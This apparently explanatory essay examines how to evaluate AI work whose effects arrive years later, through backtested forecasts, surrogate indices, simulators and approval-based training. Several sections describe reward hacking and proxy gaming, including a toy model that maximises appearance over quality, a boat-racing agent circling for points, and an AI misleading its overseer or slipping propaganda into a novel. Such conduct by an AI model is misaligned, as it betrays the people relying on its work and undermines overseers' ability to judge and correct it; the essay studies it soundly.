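A backtest can include only *resolved questions*, those with known answers, and this skews the sample. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

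Questions with distant deadlines have the opposite bias. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" to that question could not have been known until 2036. In another set, at least 10% were easy to answer for the same reason.

For slow outcomes, the bias can outweigh everything else. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether some event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year. After two years, about ten of the events have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. All the answered questions have resolved to yes, but only about 40 of the 100 will have resolved to yes after ten years. A model trained on the first ten would learn to answer yes to nearly every question.

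Stock prices show how much selection can matter even without such deadlines. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on American share prices from 2011 to 2023 and tested them on dates from May 2025. They kept only the cases in which the evidence available at the time supported the later price movement. Their larger model's score doubled on these cases, from 27.4 to 54.7 out of 100. But an untrained rule that follows a share's recent trend also did much better on them, scoring 42.5 in the last test period, compared with 28.3 on all 412 candidates. Guo and colleagues report that their larger model still led on the full set, with 35.2, while the smaller one fell below the simple rule.

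Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. That removes the bias, but it also excludes outcomes that take longer than the time since the model's cutoff. In October 2026, that time was about eighteen months for a Qwen3 model released in April 2025. A developer would need a model frozen by the autumn of 2023 to include outcomes as slow as the ministry's three-year trial, and one from 2006 to include the pupils' earnings.

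### A longer past

The limit applies to the forecast, not to the age of the work, which helps somewhat. Courts rule every month on contracts that lawyers drafted years ago. The SCORE replications, published in April 2026, covered papers from 2009 to 2018. A developer could show those papers to a model with a 2025 cutoff, ask which of the 274 claims would replicate, and score the answers today. SCORE's teams had shared some results by 2023, so the developer would have to check whether any had leaked into the training data. A subtler problem is that the model would judge a 2009 paper knowing sixteen years of later research, which it would not have when an overseer needs an opinion on a new paper.

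Developers could also train models on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918, surveys several such projects. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A developer could ask the 1999 version of ChronoGPT to forecast the effects of that year's school reforms, then check the forecasts against what the pupils earned in their twenties.

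It is hard to confirm that such a model contains no information about later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests this with questions on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models generally could not answer questions about events after their cutoffs. But a model that fails on the events of 1950 may be bad at answering questions about any period, so the testers also have to check that it can answer questions about events before its cutoff. A modern language model helped to choose the questions, which favours events that people still write about.

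Old models are also weak. The model in that paper learned from 54 billion tokens, very few by current standards. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model old enough to be free of leaks is too outdated to stand in for a current one in an audit. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for training. A model with an earlier cutoff has more past events left to learn from, but a recent model knows more about the present and forecasts better. The paper suggests training current models on older events they don't remember well. The share prices used by Guo and colleagues may be an example, since a model is unlikely to have memorised what most shares did on most days.

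A short window also limits the range of conditions a model can learn from. All 5,120 of Turtel and colleagues' training questions came from the same seven months, and a model that learned from a period of growth might do badly in a recession.

Training can also shorten the forecasting horizon. Suppose a model with a January cutoff trains on questions from February to December. If the questions come in random order, a reward for naming the winner of a November election may help the model answer an earlier question about the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches December's questions, it has learned from the outcomes of the previous ten months, so it is practising forecasts a few weeks ahead rather than eleven months. Paleka and colleagues have no ready solution, but say developers need a way to penalise memorising events while still rewarding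 good forecasts.

### From quick questions to slow ones

Since quick questions are much easier to find, developers would like to train models on them and apply the resulting skill to slow ones. In a 2021 online exchange with Christiano, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that trial and error is very difficult on real tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. He thought developers would probably teach models to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops and rely on that skill transferring to slower tasks. He compared this to the way a person new to a field can learn quickly from verbal instructions.

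Christiano thought it plausible that a model could generalize from time horizons of 100 days to 10,000. If training already covers tasks lasting from one second to one month, the longest is more than two million times the length of the shortest, and extending to two years adds only another factor of 24. Ngo replied that a longer task is often a different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes, for example, has little to do with reducing it over ten years. He allowed that prediction might be an exception because it is such a natural concept. Christiano considered this a wide-open empirical question.

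Later experiments have tested parts of it. *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains of linked school mathematics problems, where length means the number of problems, not elapsed time. The skill carried over to slightly longer chains. Training on chains of up to three raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, and training on chains of up to four raised success on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%. But the original model solved about 83% of single problems, so it would have solved about 47% of chains of four, rather than 6.7%, if chains required only the ability to solve each problem. Long chains evidently require some further ability, and *h1* concludes that models need training on long chains to acquire it.

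Forecasts about distant events can be checked for consistency before the events happen. If a model gives a 70% chance that tutored pupils will be ahead in 2028 and a 45% chance that they won't, at least one forecast must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues checked a model's forecasts about 2025 to 2028 before and after training it on news questions that had resolved by April 2025. *OpenForecaster*, their online account of the work, reports that the forecasts became more consistent overall. One measure of inconsistency, based on the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the contradictions, fell by 15%, and another fell by 4%. But inconsistencies between a question and its opposite, like those in the tutoring example, rose by 46% and 37% on the same two measures.

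Consistency is also much easier to achieve than accuracy. A model that assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question always gives a question and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, even if it has learned nothing about the subject.

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing against slow outcomes, with forecasts up to 126 trading days ahead, or about six months. But they trained and tested on the same range of horizons, so their results don't show whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long range. A developer could test this now by taking a model released in April 2025, training it only on questions that resolved within a week, and scoring it on questions that took a year.

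### Reaching further towards the wrong thing

Good results in such a test would answer only part of Christiano's concern. He expected that models might learn to plan over long horizons while still pursuing what had been easy to measure over short ones. For example, a model trained on thousands of school reforms, with rewards based on reading tests at the end of each term, might learn to aim for children who read well or for high test scores. Both aims would lead to similar plans in training. Over twenty years, a model with the second aim might plan competently for high scores, drilling pupils for one test after another, and produce adults who never read books.

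Ngo thought a better outcome was likely, because he expected a model that has practised following a very wide range of instructions to learn to do what people ask. Early in training, the model is too weak to fool anyone, so trying to look good and trying to be good lead to much the same behaviour. He suspected that following instructions is the more natural motive to learn. Christiano answered that "do what the person would rate highly" fits the training just as well, and fits better wherever raters make mistakes. Long horizons are equally unfamiliar under either motive, so they don't help predict which one a model will learn.

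Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about whether later checks would catch the problem. Developers need cheap, fast ratings for training, but they can study a released system for years. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines doing so. He argued that a system never trained on these slower evaluations would have had no practice at gaming them, and that long-term trial and error is too slow to teach it much. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the fast ratings and the slower evaluations, because developers will look for training methods that do well on the slower ones. He also thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of plans that took a year.

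Ngo seems right that a developer who must wait a year for each result can't do much trial and error. But for the same reason, those results would do little to correct a system that had learned the wrong aim. Better backtesting also weakens his argument. With 10,000 old cases, a developer can run a year-long evaluation in an afternoon and repeat it until the model passes, which gives the model plenty of practice on it. Developers may therefore have to keep some old cases out of training, so that they still have a slow check that no model has learned to pass.

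## Can an early measurement or a simulation stand in for the late outcome?

Developers can use past cases to train a model to forecast, but not to score a plan that nobody has carried out. They could instead score the plan by an early measurement that is believed to predict the late outcome, such as reading scores at age nine in place of earnings at twenty-six. Statisticians call such a measurement a *surrogate*. Doctors and economists have relied on surrogates for decades, long enough to check some of them against the late outcomes.

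### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Children who own many books tend to earn more as adults, but giving a child a box of books may not change what that child earns. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then

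P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

For the tutoring plan, this means tutored and untutored pupils with the same reading score at age nine must have the same prospects at twenty-six.

An early measurement can be a poor stand-in for the late outcome if the treatment also affects that outcome by another route. If tutors make children more confident as well as better at reading, the children will earn more than their reading scores predict. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the similar example of class size, which may affect earnings through skills that standardised tests don't fully capture.

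An early measurement can also be a poor stand-in for the late outcome when a hidden cause affects both. For example, parents who read to their children may raise the children's test scores and also raise their later earnings in ways that don't depend on the scores. A tutored pupil who scores 100 might have scored only 90 without the tutor, and so probably gets less help at home than an untutored pupil who scores 100. The tutored pupil may therefore earn less, in which case an estimate based on scores would overstate the benefit of tutoring. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for estimating long-term effects despite such hidden causes.

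### The surrogate index

Several early measurements together are more likely to meet Prentice's criterion than one alone, because they cover more of the routes by which a treatment works. Athey and colleagues combine them into a single number, the *surrogate index*. The method needs two sets of data. The experiment shows who received the treatment and what the early measurements were, but not the late outcome. A set of older records shows the early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't show who received any treatment. The calculation has three steps:

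1. Use the older records to fit an equation that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and people's backgrounds.
2. Apply the equation to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is that person's surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of the treated group with that of the untreated group.

Imagine that in the ministry's older records each extra point in reading at nine goes with £50 a year in later earnings, and each extra point in maths with £80. The trial finds that tutoring raises reading by four points but lowers maths by one, because the sessions replace some maths lessons. The estimated effect on earnings is then

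4 × £50 − 1 × £80 = £120 a year

Without the index, the official would have to guess whether four points of reading are worth one point of maths.

The method assumes that the treated and untreated groups were alike at the start, which random assignment ensures, and that the surrogates meet Prentice's criterion. It also assumes *comparability*, meaning people with the same early measurements and backgrounds have the same prospects in both sets of data. That may not hold here, because the ministry would be using the careers of people who are twenty-six today, and were nine in about 2009, to predict those of children who will be looking for work in the 2040s.

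Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In an experiment in Riverside County, researchers had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues tried to recover this result from the early quarters alone, using data on 13,725 people in three other counties as the older records.

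| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Six quarters of data were therefore enough to predict the effect over nine years closely. The index did about as well for earnings, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter against an actual gain of $249. The programme's benefits faded, so an estimate that assumed the early effect would last would have been 11.7 points, nearly double the actual effect.

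Technology companies often use something close to that simpler method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". They estimate the long-run effect on a measure by taking the short-run effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A factor of 0.55 would have given the right answer in Riverside, but someone would have had to learn it from an earlier programme.

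The GAIN result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that went into the index. Over the remaining thirty quarters, the true effect is about 5.3 points and the index's estimate is about 5.0, which is still very close. More seriously, only the nine-year results show that six quarters were enough. An analyst with three quarters of data would have estimated 4.2 points, with a small standard error and no clear warning that the estimate was too low. Athey and colleagues suggest testing an index against intermediate results as they arrive, which would help.

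The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test. People in Riverside worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record. This probably did little harm to the estimate, because a gap that affects the treated and untreated groups equally cancels out when they are compared. But without Prentice's criterion, the other two assumptions and the six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points in employment to a rise of 12.4.

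*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also tested the index in business, using it to decide which digital subscribers to the *Boston Globe* should receive discounts. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on eighteen months of actual revenue. By contrast, choosing discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the newspaper was already doing.

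In both tests, the early measurement was much like the late outcome. Early employment predicted later employment, and early revenue predicted later revenue. Reading scores have less in common with earnings, and many surrogates in medicine differ about as much from the outcomes they stand in for.

### When the late results came in

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that could suppress the extra beats, hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its doctors first gave the drugs to survivors, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had decreased to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo. Judged by the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, the drug had therefore worked for every patient in the comparison.

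Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats were a sign of danger, but the drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm in ways that killed people. The extra beats therefore failed Prentice's criterion, because two patients with equally few of them had very different prospects if only one was taking the drug. The correlation between extra beats and death that had persuaded doctors came mostly from people who weren't taking the drugs.

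The trial took less than two years to produce a result on these drugs, both of which American regulators had approved before it began. Doctors could have had that result much sooner if someone had started the trial earlier.

Cancer drugs provide a larger sample. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or the time before the disease gets worse.

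Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up the 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024). After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

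At least nine uses therefore received regular approval without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. One reason is that the confirmatory trial may itself rely on a surrogate. Of the 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on overall survival and 21 on the time before the disease got worse. A developer that collects "late verdicts" on AI work could easily end up checking one surrogate against another in the same way.

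The 43% doesn't measure how often the surrogates were right. A trial can miss a real benefit, particularly if patients in the control group receive the drug once their disease gets worse. The figure also excludes drugs that failed on the surrogate, some of which might have helped. A dying patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept worse odds. But using tumour shrinkage to train an AI system to design drugs would reward many designs with no demonstrated benefit to patients.

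### Forecasts of replication

A forecast can also serve as an early substitute for an outcome. Scientific replication is a good test of this because the forecasts can be checked against the replications when they finish. The SCORE programme collected forecasts for 3,000 papers by two methods. In Replication Markets, people filled in surveys for a reward and traded contracts that paid out according to the replication results. In repliCATS, small groups held a structured discussion of each paper, and software combined their estimates.

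*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two claims. Since roughly half of SCORE's claims replicated, guessing would have got about half right. With only 37 replications, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 points either way.

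Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a claim which replicated received a higher forecast than one which didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, so they ranked about one pair in four wrongly.

These results are similar to older ones. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Anna Dreber and colleagues, 2015) found that markets classified 71% of 41 psychology studies correctly. *Predicting replicability* (Michael Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects and found that markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. Forecasting seems to have improved little in a decade, perhaps because published papers don't contain enough information for better forecasts. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola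 and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It concluded that running a replication is still much more informative than forecasting it.

Developers would prefer an automatic forecaster, because a training run needs far more scores than people can supply. SCORE funded three such systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that there were many human judgements to learn from but few replication results, so the designers built the systems to predict the judgements. The systems matched the spread of those judgements to a modest degree, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Each system was in effect a surrogate for expert judgement, which was itself a surrogate for replication, and it lost the little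 information that the experts had about replication.

Later systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which teams received the results of some replications and scored other claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds, using each team's best model:

| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
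|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | four points above the bottom fifth | not given |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first to 0.66 in the second. This improvement is encouraging, but 0.66 is still below what SCORE's human forecasters achieved on a different set of claims.

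In the third round, the claims came from research on health behaviour instead of SCORE's sample. The models still distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones, but their most confident forecasts came true much less often than their confidence implied. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds, and cautions that 41 claims is a small sample. This looks like a failure of comparability, even though the change of subject was fairly mild.

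### A business that runs in computer time

A simulator can shorten the wait without an early measurement by running through the whole period on a computer. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated produce wholesaler, GPT-6 Astra makes about 26 calls to its language model on each of the 90 days, so it finishes a full quarter in about 2,300 calls without waiting for customers.

The team built six businesses and ran each in three versions. In the first, customers kept ordering no matter what happened. In the second, customers who received short deliveries gradually ordered less. In the third, the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21. The three versions looked identical on the first morning, so a model could tell which one it was in only from later events. The team could also compare versions to see whether a model was responding to customers leaving or would have acted the same way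 anyway.

Sixteen leading models played a total of 859 quarters. Only three beat the average profit of $6,412 made by a fixed rule that ordered enough for expected demand plus a day and a half's reserve. GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, while a script based on the practices of real wholesalers made $10,795. The models often failed to act on their own demand forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written one down, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

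The team also took fifty cases where two of the models had written that they should restock a product, rewound the simulator, and replayed the cases with those orders placed. The quarter's net value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The team trained a smaller open model on four businesses, used a fifth to choose the instructions and settings, and kept the sixth for a final test. The trained model protected its customers more reliably but still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on the sixth business, where GPT-6 Astra made $1,969. It held too little stock, so it had to buy emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price to keep its promises. It spent $11,868 a quarter on these supplies, compared with $4,190 for Astra.

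The trained model's skill at shifting orders away from an unreliable supplier also failed to carry over from the fifth business to the sixth. When the cheapest supplier became unreliable in the fifth, the model cut that supplier's share of its orders from 64% to 47%. In the sixth, where the reliable alternatives took two days to deliver instead of one, the share rose from 67% to 75%. The extra day was probably enough to cause the failure, and a real wholesaler would differ from the simulated ones in many more ways.

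### What a simulator has to get right

Bansal and colleagues learned from an early failure to model the whole business. They first trained a model on a single decision, how many onions to order after running out, and scored each morning's order by its estimated effect on profit. The scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. Onions share lorries, storage and cash with everything else, so each order also affected fees, spoilage and the money available for other products, which the short-run score left out.

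A simulation also has to end at some point. A buyer graded on day 90 could save money by neglecting customers in the last few weeks, because most of the resulting lost orders would come after the grading. The simulator prevents this by valuing unsold stock cautiously and deducting an estimate of the business lost over the next 28 days. That deduction is itself a surrogate for what would have happened after day 90. A simulation of the tutoring plan that ended when the pupils were twenty-six would need a similar estimate for the rest of their careers.

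The penalty for a crash can distort what a model learns. An attempt that ended early, for example because of a malformed command, counted as a loss of about $65,000. When the team trained directly on dollar profits, one crash in a group of four made the other three attempts look excellent, even when they had done more than $3,000 worse than the recorded run used for comparison. Over six updates, the average output grew from about 4,200 tokens per call to 10,500, and the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 50%. The last two updates began earlier in the quarter, which may explain part of the decline. A simpler reward, given for beating the recorded run, avoided most of these problems.

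The delayed effect is the hardest part to simulate. The team estimated hourly demand from public sales data, took prices from government reports, and asked wholesalers to check the workflow. But it set the rule for how customers respond itself. Under that rule, a customer whose deliveries run 10% short for three weeks eventually cuts its orders by two-thirds. The team also kept only delayed effects that could noticeably reduce profits in at least four of the six businesses. Delayed consequences may therefore matter more in the simulator than in an ordinary company.

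Nobody has shown that high scores in this simulator lead to high profits at a real wholesaler. That would be fairly easy to test, because a real quarter also takes 90 days. A simulator for the tutoring plan would need a rule linking reading at nine to earnings at twenty-six, which is what the ministry wanted to find out. It could work out the consequences of an assumed link in seconds, but it couldn't show that the assumption is right.

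### Why training strains a surrogate

The problem with the onion score can also arise without a simulator. A measurement may predict an outcome well while people only observe it, then stop predicting it once a model is trained to raise the measurement. Athey and colleagues give a simple example from advertising. If all the advertisements in a company's records are informative, people who click on them tend to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But a misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks from people who have no interest in buying.

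A small example shows how far this can go. An evaluator scores reform plans early by adding up two things, quality and appearance. One unit of effort buys either one point of quality or two points of appearance. Only quality affects the pupils. At first the plans come from human advisers who divide their effort equally between the two but differ in how much effort they make:

| Total effort | Quality | Appearance | Early score |
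|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Quality is always a third of the score, so the score ranks these plans perfectly. An analyst with years of records would find the score to be an excellent surrogate.

Then a developer trains a model to maximise the score, with ten units of effort for each plan. If the model spends *e* units on quality, it gets *e* points for quality and 2 × (10 − *e*) for appearance, so

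score = *e* + 2 × (10 − *e*) = 20 − *e*

Every unit put into quality now lowers the score by one. The plan with the highest score, 20, has zero quality, though the old records would have predicted about 6.7. Prentice's criterion held for the human advisers but fails here, because even when the score is known, learning that a trained model wrote the plan greatly changes the estimate of its quality.

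The damage might not show at first. A model that began like the weakest adviser, with six units of effort divided equally, could raise its score by adding effort. If it moved to ten units, still divided equally, quality would rise from 3 to 5. Further training would shift effort towards appearance and reduce quality only once the model had no more effort to add. An evaluator who checked the late outcomes of plans from early in training would find an improvement and might wrongly conclude that more training would raise quality further.

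The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, the first improvements in appearance usually take less effort than later ones, so a trained model would probably produce a mixture of quality and appearance. The result also depends on how many points each unit of effort adds. If better checks reduced this to 0.9 points for appearance, the best strategy would be to put all ten units into quality. A surrogate can therefore survive training even if it can be gamed, but only if improving the work is the least laborious way to raise it.

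Using several surrogates helps with this. Athey and colleagues recommend measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, and say that using several different tests reduces teaching to the test. Each extra measurement removes some easy ways of raising the total. But training a model can still find ways to exploit whatever the whole set misses, because it can try far more options than the people who originally produced the data. A drug company might take a few dozen compounds into trials in a decade, whereas DeepSeek's software scored millions of answers in a single training run.

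GAIN suggests how this might happen with a respectable surrogate. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more emphasis on education and training, and the index worked despite this difference. But a system that searched thousands of possible programmes for the highest six-quarter index would tend to find ones that got people into jobs quickly, including jobs that ended in the seventh quarter. The GAIN data don't show how well the index would predict nine years of employment for those programmes.

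### What it takes to check a surrogate

Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions cannot be tested if one dataset records the treatment and another records the late outcome. Testing them requires following some treated people and a comparison group until the late outcome is known. Evaluators who use surrogates therefore need fewer late outcomes, but they still need some. The team proposes a public library of which early measurements matched the long-term results for each kind of programme. One nine-year study of job training could then support estimates for many later programmes after only a year and a half.

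A developer could use such a library to score AI work, and for plans that resemble past ones this seems the most promising early substitute. But the library would need entries for many kinds of work, and each entry would hold only while conditions stayed roughly the same. The forecasts of replication became less reliable when the claims came from a different field. Training on a surrogate changes conditions much more directly, because it changes how the work is produced. The developer would then need late results for work by models trained on that surrogate, and those models may be retired before the results arrive.

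Some steps between the early measurement and the late outcome are short enough to check in time. If the developer trained a model on pupils' scores at the end of their first term of tutoring, the ministry's three-year trial would show whether gains in those scores lasted until the pupils were nine. The evidence that scores at nine lead to higher earnings would still come from people who went to school before any AI system was trained to raise pupils' scores.

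## Can approval given in advance replace the outcome?

If no early measurement predicts the pupils' earnings well enough, the developer can use approval-directed AI, which learns from an overseer's ratings and needs no outcome. But the overseer has to foresee effects that nobody has observed. AI safety researchers disagree about whether people can do this well enough and whether relying on approval is safer than rewarding results.

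### Who has to predict the effects

In 2020 Richard Ngo published a critique of *myopic training*, which scores each action separately and gives it no credit for later events. Ordinary reinforcement learning does give that credit, so a model can learn to take an action because it leads to a high score many steps later. A myopically trained model will do useful long-term work only if the score for each action includes somebody's estimate of that action's long-term effects.

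Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the method in the comments. He argued that somebody has to predict an action's effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score it. If the overseer doesn't predict them, the agent will, and developers can't yet verify that an agent's idea of a good result matches theirs. Shah also expected small mistakes in approval to do less damage than small mistakes in a reward. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each move would have objected to the circling, even if they hadn't thought to forbid it beforehand.

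Ngo mainly objected that this moves the hardest part of the work from the agent to the overseer, who may be worse at it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from a simple rule about who had won. Ngo thought that scoring each move on its merits would have delayed the program by years or decades, because its developers would first have had to work out the advantages of moves that no human player understood.

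He gave a more everyday example, in which an AI system sends an email. An overseer who must immediately rate the email has to guess how the recipient will take it. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a score of zero, wait for the reply, and score that instead. The software then passes the credit back to the email. Similarly, an overseer can judge a speech more easily after seeing the audience's reaction, or a company idea after somebody has tried it.

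This advantage shrinks as the delay grows, as Ngo conceded. He wrote that for plans lasting years or decades, waiting would take too long, so the scores would have to include predictions whichever method the developer used. His objection therefore applies best to the parts of the tutoring plan that produce an early response, such as an advertisement for tutors that attracts few applicants. It applies less well to the pupils' earnings at twenty-six, which take twenty years to observe.

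### Whether approval is a reward in disguise

Ngo also argued that an overseer who rates actions by their expected results is already working out a reward mentally. He showed that any set of approval scores can be converted into rewards that favour the same behaviour. Leaving out the discount that training methods often apply to later rewards, the conversion is

reward for an action = its approval − the highest approval available at the next step

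Suppose the ministry's AI system can start by counting the available tutors or by hiring immediately, and then makes one more decision. Nothing follows that second decision, so its reward equals its approval.

| First action | Approval | Highest approval at next step | First reward | Last reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tutors | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Hire at once | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

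The totals match the original approvals, so a model that maximises total reward will count the tutors first, as the overseer wanted. Shah accepted the mathematics but saw no reason to do the conversion. A model trained on approval learns directly that counting is better, while one trained on the rewards has to discover that the action with the smaller first reward leads to a larger reward later. This recreates the credit assignment problem that the overseer had already solved.

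Shah also accepted a less comforting implication of the equivalence, which is that scoring a model one step at a time doesn't stop it from thinking further ahead. A capable model may predict how tutoring will affect the pupils simply because that helps it predict the official's rating.

They disagreed more about manipulation. Shah pointed out that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one, which would deal with the email. Ngo replied that this brings back the danger the method was supposed to remove. If a model's early actions mislead the overseer about how well things turned out, the overseer will approve of all those actions, and training will reinforce them.

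Ngo doubted that even pure foresight would prevent this. He imagined a model writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda for AI spread through the book. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest, and the imagined propaganda may be persuasive too. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to have that effect, he argued, they are also too vague for supervising something like rocket design, where the choice of bolts matters months later. His argument seems less convincing for the tutoring plan, because the official needs a good estimate of how many tutors will apply but doesn't need to foresee the wording of the AI system's next memo.

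Towards the end of the exchange, Shah suggested that their main disagreement was whether people can give approval without estimating consequences, and Ngo broadly accepted this. Shah thought they can, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they decide this by predicting the consequences. Ngo thought people naturally judge by outcomes, and that rules of thumb would give little guidance about the new strategies that make an advanced system worth having. Shah granted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences, but he hoped overseers would stay more capable than the agents they train, with help from other AI systems. Ngo had been considering that case too, and left the question open.

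Both are partly right about the tutoring plan. The official can reject the plan without forecasting its results if it is unlawful or depends on deceiving parents. But to choose between tutoring and teacher training, the official has to estimate how much pupils would gain from each.

### Judging the method

People sometimes trust work because of how it was done. In a 2022 essay for Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for training AI on this kind of judgement. They contrasted *outcome supervision*, which scores the final result, with *process supervision*, which scores the steps that lead to it. Process supervision is attractive because it still works where there are no outcomes to score, and their examples include policy and forecasts over several decades.

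Archaeologists, for instance, cannot check the age of the first stone tools against a known answer. They trust their estimates because they understand how to date the sediment around the tools. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them in space. The telescope did work, as its first full-colour images showed three months after the essay came out.

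Engineers had also trusted the process that made the Hubble Space Telescope, but its main mirror had the wrong shape because the contractor had relied on a faulty measuring device. NASA found out only after the launch in 1990. Webb's engineers had tested components on the ground for years, so much of their confidence in the method came from earlier outcomes on a smaller scale.

To use process supervision on a long task, a developer has to divide it into short steps that make sense on their own. Ought gives the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person makes the question precise, searches for studies, and checks whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias. Only studies that pass every check go into the summary. The official could divide the tutoring plan similarly, asking whether the cited trials involved six-year-olds, whether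 their tutors had comparable training, and whether the country has enough such tutors. Different experts could answer these questions within weeks.

The plan could still fail even if the tutoring evidence and the budget are both sound. Larger classes, for example, might drive experienced teachers out of the profession and cancel the benefit of the tutoring. Somebody has to judge the plan as a whole, which requires another forecast.

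Ought admits in its essay that process supervision may lose out in practice, because a developer can nearly always raise any one measure by training the whole system on it directly. Ought hopes the system could include an evaluator that rejects changes that make the parts harder to understand. On the forum version of the essay, a reader asked why the system's maintainers would want that evaluator, given the pressure to improve results. Another replied that a system trained on results alone may behave badly in new conditions, which its maintainers would care about. Slow work has no final results to train on at first, so the pressure will probably shift to whatever can be measured soon, such as test scores at the end of term.

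### Reading the code and running it

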